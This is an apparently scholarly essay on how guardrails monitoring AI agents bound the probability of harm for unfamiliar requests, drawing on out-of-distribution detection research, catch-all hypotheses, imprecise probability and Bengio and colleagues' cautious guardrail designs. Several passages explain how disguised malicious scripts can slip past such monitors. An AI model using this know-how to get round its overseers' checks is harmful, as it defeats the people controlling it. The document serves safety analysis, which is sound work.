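If a guardrail could recognise new kinds of request, it could use the past rate for familiar ones and handle the others differently. Many detectors are designed to recognise new kinds of input, usually by checking whether a model is unsure of its answer or whether its internal representation of the input is far from those of the training examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither check measures novelty. They trained an image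 classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distance to detect pictures of dogs, which were new to it. The detector's ranking score was 0.537, when guessing would give 0.5. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented them alike. In the same way, a guardrail that has learned to tell routine updates from faulty ones may represent a disguised theft as a routine update.

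The opposite mistake is to treat a familiar case as new because of its format. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a test of whether a guardrail model can match two versions of the same case in different formats, such as a user's prompt and a record of an agent's actions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's closest match was the same case only 18 percent of the time, though a training method designed for this did better.

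In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that it can be impossible for a system trained only on familiar inputs to learn to flag unfamiliar ones. This can happen even if no input belongs to both groups, because any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between them. Detection becomes possible under further conditions, such as a fixed minimum distance between the two groups. They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data often meet such conditions, and Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also notes that the conditions behind some impossibility results may not hold in practice. A minimum distance is plausible between appointments and prescriptions, but much less so for a disguised script, because the disguise is meant to remove that distance.

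A guardrail could keep updating its model of normal requests as new ones arrive. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) proves a limit on this as well. Suppose a detector may flag at most 10 percent of harmless inputs, and the kind of input that used to be the most unusual tenth now makes up 14.5 percent of the total. Every input could be harmless, with unusual ones having become more common. Or ordinary inputs could be unchanged, with 5 percent of all inputs being outliers that look exactly like the most unusual tenth of the other 95 percent (9.5 percent plus 5 percent is 14.5 percent). The two streams are identical, so no detector can tell them apart without learning some outcomes. It may flag only 10 percent of the stream, in case every input is harmless, so it catches at most 10/14.5, or 69 percent, of the outliers.

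Freezing the detector does not solve the problem. In Balachandran's tests, detectors set to a 10 percent false alarm rate on old data averaged 19.4 percent on new data.

### Shared mechanisms and different harm rates

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues offers a more principled reason to expect the future to resemble the past. In their causal models, every variable has a mechanism, a function that computes its value from its causes and random noise. They require every future variable to have the same mechanism as some past variable. This formalises the assumption that causal laws, like the laws of physics, don't change over time.

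This is hard to dispute as an assumption about laws, but it doesn't imply that harm rates stay the same. For example, suppose deleting a file does harm if a program needs the file and no backup exists. On the company's old servers, programs need 10 percent of the files that the agent deletes, and 5 percent of files have no backup. If the two are independent, the harm rate is 0.5 percent. On its new servers, programs need the same 10 percent, but 80 percent of files have no backup, so the harm rate is 8 percent, 16 times as high, even though the mechanism is the same.

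Mechanism sharing therefore supports only half of the bound for mild shifts. It gives a reason to think that the harm probability gⱼ stays constant for cases with the same causes, but it doesn't limit r, because those causes can become more or less common. A single past example also meets the requirement, which is far too few to estimate a rate.

Past data may also fail to show how a mechanism behaves when the causes take values outside the recorded range, even if the mechanism is the same there. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives two functions that differ by about 0.2 percent over the range of the training data. Beyond that range, the difference is roughly 100,000 times as large. If the clinic's agent has only ever sent 50 reminders a day, its records fit a message service that can handle 50,000 just as well as one that will fail at 500.

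This requirement helps most with the hypotheses the guardrail represents, since a guardrail that has learned how backups work can apply that knowledge to a new server. For the catch-all, the guardrail has not represented the relevant mechanism, so it can't check what state the causes are in.

The design's accuracy guarantee has a related gap, because it allows for overconfidence on rare questions. Its formal condition, epistemic caution, counts a failure whenever the Predictor is much more confident than the ideal posterior. At a level of 2 percent, for example, the Predictor fails if it estimates the probability of harm at below 1 percent when the posterior probability is above 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions asked in deployment, the share of those questions on which it fails shrinks towards zero with more training.

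In the attack example, 5,000 of 100 million requests, or 1 in 20,000, are unexplained attacks. A Predictor that failed on only 1 question in 20,000 would have an excellent average record, but it could still be overconfident about every one of those attacks. Attackers would also repeat whatever worked, which would change the questions the Predictor receives. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial questions from their analysis.

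### The cost of treating novelty as danger

A defender of the average rate can reply that most new uses of an agent are harmless. The clinic connects its agent to the pharmacy for help with prescriptions, and next month it may ask the agent for letters in Portuguese. A guardrail that treated every unfamiliar request as dangerous would block much of an agent's useful work. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that, for systems that moderate toxic text, a statistically detectable change in the inputs does not always make the system less safe.

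Some researchers treat departures from the typical as a warning. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones, then used it to flag prompts that looked different. On two benchmarks of offensive language and hate speech, when the threshold was set to catch 95 percent of harmful prompts, the detector wrongly flagged 2.0 and 3.5 percent of safe ones, compared with 75.2 and 61.7 percent for the best competing method. These results weaken the claim that a guardrail must block nearly everything if it treats novelty as a warning.

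However, the safe prompts in those comparisons came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the false alarm rates may understate how often new kinds of safe requests would be flagged. Ganguly and colleagues also assume that attacks have to depart from normal language, which is more plausible for scrambled text than for a polite, ordinary-looking request with a bad purpose.

If 1 in 10,000 requests were an attack, only about 1 in 210 flagged requests would be an attack, even with a 2 percent false alarm rate. That share would be far lower with a less selective classifier, such as the published one that caught every attack in Akhi's test but also flagged 332 of 418 harmless prompts.

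I think the reply is a good argument against a rule that blocks everything new, but it does not justify using the old average. A guardrail with a strict threshold needs more than evidence that requests are mostly harmless. In the attack example, 79 percent of unexplained requests are harmless, but the update script should pass only if more than 98.2 percent of cases like it are. The claim that new uses are nearly always harmless is also a base rate, and the engineers would need records of earlier new uses to support it. Those records would provide little evidence about disguised requests, which become more common as attackers learn what the guardrail allows.

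### A test with a frozen date

The engineers can test how well their rate applies to new cases by extending the earlier check on their counting rules, which compared a fixed h with later cases. On a chosen date, such as 1 January, they save the guardrail's list of hypotheses and a forecast for h with a range. They let the guardrail keep learning as usual but judge every later case against the saved list, so a case can count as unexplained even if the current guardrail explains it. At the end of the period, they compare the forecast with the share of unexplained cases that did harm.

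Suppose engineers forecast that 1 percent of unexplained cases are harmful, and 300 such cases arrive. They expect about three harmful ones and decide beforehand to reject the forecast if there are eight or more. If the forecast is right, they will reject it about 1 percent of the time. If the true rate is 5 percent, they will reject it about 98 percent of the time. In the attack example, about 1.5 requests in 10,000 are unexplained, so collecting 300 cases takes about 2 million requests.

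The dates allow a more direct test of exchangeability. If the cases are exchangeable, every order is equally likely, so harmful cases should not bunch together at the end. If 6 of 60 unexplained cases do harm and all six are among the last 20, the probability of that under random shuffling is about 1 in 1,300. The engineers would then have good reason not to use the overall rate of 10 percent for the next case, even if it matched the forecast exactly.

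Security researchers already run tests like this on classifiers. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), researchers trained a malware detector on three months of data and then tested it on each later month without updating it. Malware from families it had never seen grew from 1.3 to 18 percent of a month's total. The detector caught 70 to 96 percent of that malware, compared with 97 to 99 percent of malware from known families. Its overall ranking score never fell below 0.9986, so that score alone would not have revealed the problem. A guardrail's operators should report unexplained cases separately for the same reason.

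Some frozen systems get worse over time, but not all do. In *DRIFT* (2026), detectors of malware-generated web addresses missed more of them as the gap between the training and test years grew, and retraining every year helped only briefly. But in *PP3D* (2025), an unchanged detector of manipulative web pages caught 97.8 percent of attacks collected well after its training data, with 1 percent false alarms. The results probably depend on how fast attackers in each field change their methods, which is a reason to run the test on the guardrail's own requests.

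Learning the outcomes takes the most time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that if a classifier's accuracy falls from 95 to 80 percent, there is no sign of the error until somebody supplies correct labels, which may take days or weeks. Blocked actions also have no observed outcome, so the engineers need another way to judge a random sample of them. If they have kept the guardrail's old lists, they can save time by choosing a freeze date in the past. They then also have to use the old version of the underlying model, because a newer one may have learned about the later incidents during training.

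One pass would be weak evidence, since the period might have been quiet. With a new freeze every month, the engineers would build a record of how much the later rate differs from the forecast. If it was usually within a factor of 2 but once reached 8 times the forecast, they would know that doubling the past rate is normally enough but occasionally far too little. That record would be a good basis for a decision about the clock change, but it would not cover the first attacker to arrive after the last freeze. The engineers would have to decide separately whether the clinic's records are valuable enough to attract an attacker.

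## Ranges and worst cases in place of a single rate

The first attacker to try a new method may resemble nothing in the clinic's records. If no class of past cases justifies a rate for such a request, a guardrail can still limit its harm estimate without choosing a value for the catch-all harm rate h. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so if S is the contribution of the represented hypotheses,

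S ≤ P(harm) ≤ S + u

For the update script, S is 0.0001 and u is 0.05, so the probability of harm is between 0.0001 and 0.0501. Calculating this range requires a value for u but no reference class. The guardrail's threshold of 0.001 lies inside the range, so the range alone doesn't determine whether to allow or block the script. It would justify allowing an action only if S + u were no higher than the threshold, and blocking an action only if S were above the threshold.

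### Assuming the worst

A cautious engineer could always set h to 1, the top of the range. As before, the script would then pass only if u were at most 0.0009. Even an action with an S of zero would need a u of 0.001 or less. An agent that handles suppliers' scripts and half-documented databases will probably propose few actions that meet this standard.

Blocking everything above 0.001 makes sense if one harmful outcome is about as bad as 1,000 blocked actions, so such caution is excessive when it prevents fewer than one harmful outcome per 1,000 blocks. Suppose 1,000 scripts like this one arrive. If h is really 1 percent, each script has a 0.0006 probability of harm, so blocking them all prevents an average of 0.6 harmful outcomes, too few to justify the blocks. If h is really 10 percent, blocking them prevents 5.1 harmful outcomes and is well justified.

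Evidence about h makes no difference to this rule, so the guardrail would still block the script after 10,000 harmless unexplained cases. It would also treat summarising an odd document no differently from adjusting a valve in a chemical plant if u were the same for both.

### A catch-all without fixed probabilities

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, also leave u open. In their "open-minded Bayesianism", a hypothesis is a set of probability assignments to the possible evidence, and the catch-all is the set of all assignments that no existing theory produces. They give the catch-all an unspecified prior between 0 and 1, and they don't say how probable it makes any piece of evidence.

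In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and checks each with a test strip. The inspector assumes a dish has a 1 percent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 percent chance in a careless one. All five strips come out positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen is careful and about 3 in 10,000 if it is careless. With equal priors, the inspector should be more than 99.9999 percent sure that the kitchen is careless. But the evidence fits both hypotheses badly, and the inspector thinks of a third, that the strips are contaminated and would be positive in any kitchen. With equal priors for all three, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen with working strips. Even if the prior for contamination is only 1 in 1,000 and the other two hypotheses share the rest equally, its posterior is about 86 percent.

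Wenmackers and Romeijn treat the inspector's new idea as a split in the catch-all. If τ is the catch-all's prior, then

τ before = prior of the new hypothesis + τ after

and the ratios between the older hypotheses stay the same. Between such splits, they recommend leaving the catch-all unmentioned and reading every probability as conditional on the truth being among the listed theories. They accept that this gives "a model that only concerns conditional belief".

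That is enough for comparing theories, but a guardrail that leaves out the catch-all is back to the rescaled average h̄, which assumes that one of the represented explanations is true. The script can still do harm if none of them is. If the guardrail keeps the catch-all but sets no limit on its probability u or its harm rate h, the probability of harm could be almost anything from 0 to 1. To reach a verdict, the guardrail needs at least a limit on u.

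Once u has a value, splitting the catch-all is useful, because the range for P(harm) is exactly u wide and each new hypothesis narrows it. Suppose the engineers hypothesize that the script rewrites appointment reminders, and assign this 0.02 of the 0.05. If such a script does harm one time in 1,000, the range becomes 0.00012 to 0.03012. If it does harm half the time, the range becomes 0.0101 to 0.0401, which is entirely above the threshold, so the guardrail can block the script without estimating h. In general, a hypothesis with probability p and harm probability g raises the bottom of the range by pg and lowers the top by p(1 − g).

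This assumes that u was right to begin with. The contaminated strips showed that the inspector's catch-all deserved far more probability than it had, and the same could be true of a guardrail's. The philosopher John Earman also worried that each new theory would leave less probability for the next. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never fixing τ, but they concede that the worry returns for anyone who does. If a guardrail starts with a u of 0.05 and gives each new hypothesis 40 percent of what remains, eight hypotheses would bring u down to about 0.0008. If all eight were harmless, even the worst-case rule would then allow the script, although a ninth explanation could still be dangerous.

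### A range that narrows with the record

Past unexplained cases can narrow the range for h itself. The statistician Peter Walley proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model for this in 1996. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, introduces it with Walley's example of a bag of coloured marbles. Six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and we want the probability that the next marble is red. One standard Bayesian method adds an imaginary marble for each category to the count, which gives 25 percent if the categories are "red" and "not red", but 22 percent if they are red, blue and green. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) also gives this dependence on how people group the outcomes as a reason to use a set of priors.

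Walley's set resembles the earlier formula for blending a narrow class with a broad one, (k + Km)/(n + K). Fix K at a small number s, and let the broad rate m take every value from 0 to 1. If k of N unexplained cases did harm, the lowest and highest estimates of h are

k/(N + s) and (k + s)/(N + s)

The lower end of the range is the rate of harm after adding s imaginary harmless cases to the record, and the upper end is the rate after adding s imaginary harmful ones. With no real cases, the range is 0 to 1. With 20 real cases, none of them harmful, and an s of 2, it is 0 to 2/22, or about 9 percent. Dividing "harmful" into "recoverable" and "permanent" does not change this range. If a single estimate were made by adding one imaginary case per category, the same division would raise it from 4.5 to 8.7 percent.

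The width of the range also shows how much evidence there is. Bernard notes that, with two categories, the standard methods give a probability of one half both before any observations and after 100 of each kind. Walley's range would shrink from 0–100 percent to 49.5–50.5 percent.

The 9 percent is the highest probability of harm in the next case that any prior in the set gives. It is not a confidence limit, which would be about 14 percent for 20 clean cases. For the update script, the range for h puts P(harm) between 0.0001 and 0.0046, which still includes the threshold. Bringing the top of the range for h below 1.8 percent would take 110 clean cases if s is 2, or 55 if s is 1.

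The choice of s matters a great deal. Bernard explains that the model learns too quickly as s approaches zero and never learns anything if s has no limit. Walley suggested a value of at most 2, according to *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022). But *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which deals with single causes that disable several components at once, concludes that with s = 2 the model learns too fast when nobody has seen a failure, pulling the estimates much too far towards zero. A guardrail with no recorded failures is in the same position.

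The same paper describes a version where analysts set bounds on both the prior rate and s. If the engineers expected h to be between 5 and 30 percent and allowed s to range from 2 to 10, 20 clean cases would give a range of about 0.5 to 10 percent. The range is wider when the data conflict with the analysts' expectations, which is sensible when a record is surprisingly clean.

Coolen and Augustin's *Learning from multinomial data* offers an alternative to Walley's model that makes no assumption about the number of possible categories, so it suits a catch-all whose contents nobody can list. Neither method helps with a disguised theft, because it is not exchangeable with harmless oddities in the booking system.

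### Pessimism about the hypotheses on the list

AI researchers have mostly applied worst-case reasoning to the represented hypotheses rather than to h. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that takes its models of the world in descending order of posterior probability until they cover a fraction β of the total, such as 95 percent. It then picks the plan whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest.

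A mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe, can act in the agent's place. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior. It hands over to the mentor if, under these models, the mentor would beat the pessimistic plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the chance of handing over falls towards zero, though they can't say how quickly.

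Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Take any such event, and imagine a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. The evidence so far fits the twin exactly as well as the true model, so observation can't eliminate it. If β is high enough for the set to include the twin, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either avoids the plan or hands over. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

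1 − (1 − β)/(cw)

where w is the prior of the true model and c is the twin's prior as a fraction of w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1 percent takes a β of 99.99999 percent.

This result covers disasters that nobody has described, without needing a harm rate. However, it requires the agent's models to include both the truth and the twin. Cohen and Hutter can meet this condition by including every computable model, but a real guardrail with a short list of hypotheses about a script may not represent the table that the script will overwrite. The result also protects against any event that has never happened before, harmful or not, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave the clinic's first letter in Portuguese to its mentor. The theorem gives no protection against a second loss of the same database.

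Bengio and colleagues use a similar idea in the more cautious guardrail of their 2024 paper. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm under any of the theories kept. A smaller α keeps more theories and makes the guardrail more cautious.

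In the server example, the leftovers hypothesis has a posterior of 0.875 and the in-use hypothesis 0.05, which is 5.4 percent of the two combined. With an α of 0.1, only the leftovers hypothesis stays in the set, so the estimate is 0.2 percent and the guardrail allows the deletion. If α is lowered to 0.05, the in-use hypothesis stays too, so the estimate rises to 60 percent and the guardrail blocks the deletion. The average over both hypotheses was about 3 percent.

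Taking the maximum helps most when theories fit all the evidence equally well but give different estimates of harm. Suppose the harm label in the data marks actual harm under one theory and recorded harm under another. The two theories make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the records, so no earlier data can distinguish them. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay in the set, and the guardrail uses the higher harm estimate.

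Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step. The maximum probability of harm across the set is then at least as high as the true probability. If the true theory has a prior of 0.2, an α below 0.01 keeps it in the set with at least 95 percent probability. But an explanation that the guardrail has never formed has a prior of zero, so no positive α meets the condition. Bengio's blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes the requirement as "a sufficiently broad prior".

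Adding the catch-all to the set would not fix this. The catch-all predicts nothing, so it is compatible with a harm probability as high as 1. The guardrail would therefore block every action for which the catch-all passed the α test. In the server example, the catch-all passes at an α of 0.05.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a game where the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. In this game, a ten-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses among ten levers. Each lever has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and a single hidden list of the same length determines the rewards for all of them. A lever's average reward is the number of positions in which both lists have a 1, and each pull adds random noise. The agent begins with all 1,024 possible hidden lists equally probable and updates after every pull. If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine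 explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set this limit close to the average reward expected from the best lever.

They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, in which each guardrail forbade any lever whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a threshold. With α close to 1, the cautious guardrail rarely forbade anything, and the agent often died. The agent also collected more reward, up to the point where early deaths began to reduce it. With α close to 0, the guardrail forbade almost everything, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. At values of α in between, the cautious guardrail performed much like the one that averages over hypotheses, sometimes better on both deaths and reward and sometimes worse on both.

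In a separate check of levers with a true explosion chance of 50 percent, the cautious estimate was usually too low when α was large. Across all levers, it was too high more often than the theorem guarantees, but the overestimates came from the safer levers. Judging the guardrail by how often it overestimated risk would therefore have missed its failures on the dangerous ones.

A guardrail that had access to the hidden list also did badly with a 10 percent threshold. If each pull has a 10 percent risk of an explosion, 25 pulls give a 93 percent chance of one, so a threshold for single actions can be far too loose for a long task.

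Applying the theorem here would require extreme caution. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95 percent assurance requires an α below about 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

The game also has no catch-all, because the hidden list is always one of the 1,024 that the agent considers. If the designers had put a 2 in the hidden list, a lever could have yielded more than the maximum predicted across all the agent's theories.

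### Comparing release with abstention

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues measures how much harm an output would add. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent probability that they will. Before releasing this estimate, the system estimates the probability of a designated harm if it releases the answer and if it releases nothing. It finds a 30 percent chance of harm after release, so it returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

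The comparison uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and the guardrail calculates

increase = log-odds of harm with release − log-odds of harm with abstention

The design counts a negative increase in the log-odds of harm as zero and withholds the output if the increase reaches a set limit. One advantage is that this leaves out harm that would happen anyway. It is also sensitive to rare harms, since going from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 is nearly the same increase in log-odds as going from 0.1 to 1 percent. However, the design raises very small probabilities to a minimum to avoid infinite log-odds. If that minimum were 0.001, the first increase would be counted as zero.

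A catch-all with a single harm rate h causes a more serious problem. The probability u that the true explanation is missing is the same whether the system releases an answer or abstains, so the catch-all adds the same amount, uh, to the probability of harm in both cases. If the represented hypotheses contribute 1 percent with release and 0.1 percent with abstention, and u is 0.05, the catch-all adds 0.05h to each, and the difference stays at 0.9 percentage points for any h.

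| h, the same on both sides | P(harm) with release | P(harm) with abstention | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 2.31 |
| 0.02 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.71 |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.93 |
| 1 | 6% | 5.1% | 0.17 |

With a limit of 1, the guardrail withholds the output in the first two rows and releases it in the last two. A more pessimistic h therefore makes this guardrail more permissive, the reverse of its effect on a guardrail with a plain threshold. Subtracting the probabilities instead would give 0.9 percentage points in every row, but then the catch-all would have no influence.

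The catch-all harm rate therefore has to depend on the action. If release does harm in 10 percent of unexplained cases and abstention in 1 percent, the probabilities are 1.5 and 0.15 percent and the increase is 2.32. If release instead does harm in 30 percent, the increase is 2.84. Estimating two rates from records is harder than estimating one, because each past case shows the result of only one choice. If nothing limits either rate, the increase could be anywhere from 0 to 4.16, and most reasonable limits give values inside that range.

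Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the safe default, and say that cases where withholding carries risk need a separate analysis. For example, stopping an agent halfway through moving the clinic's bookings to a new database could leave some patients in neither system. They also assume that the ideal guardrail keeps the total added risk acceptable, but don't derive this from the rule for single outputs. If 50 releases each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects added up, the odds would rise almost 150-fold.

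### What each choice costs

The table compares the three approaches on the update script, using a plain threshold. It shows the value of h and the verdict for three possible records of unexplained cases, with s set to 2 in Walley's range.

| Harmful cases in the record | Observed average | Walley's range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0%: allow | 0–9.1%: no verdict | 100%: block |
| 0 of 200 | 0%: allow | 0–1.0%: allow | 100%: block |
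| 5 of 50 | 10%: block | 9.6–13.5%: block | 100%: block |

The average is falsely precise because it gives the same result for 20 clean cases as for 200. The worst-case rule blocks too much, since it stops the script even after 200 clean cases. Walley's range distinguishes all three records, but it leaves the engineers undecided in the first row. With a strict threshold and few records, they will probably be in that situation most often.

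They could then compare how harmful each mistake might be. Suppose again that a harmful outcome is as bad as 1,000 blocks, and that 1,000 scripts have the first record. If h is really 9.1 percent, allowing them all does as much harm as about 4,600 blocks, which is 3,600 more than blocking them. If h is really zero, blocking them does 1,000 blocks' worth of harm, which is 900 more than allowing them. An engineer who wants to limit the largest possible mistake would block the scripts, and wouldn't have to claim that h is 9 percent.

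Referring the undecided scripts to a person is better still if reviewing a script is much less disruptive than blocking it and the reviewer is usually right. It is doubtful that reviewers are that reliable, since human testers approved 86 percent of the planted dangerous commands in Anthropic's August experiment. Cohen and Hutter's mentor acts in the agent's place instead of judging its plan. They point out that a mentor who could be trusted never to stumble into a disaster may still fail to recognise a plan that leads to it. For the clinic, this would mean having a technician make the supplier's changes by hand, which takes longer than approving a script but depends less on anyone spotting what is wrong with it.
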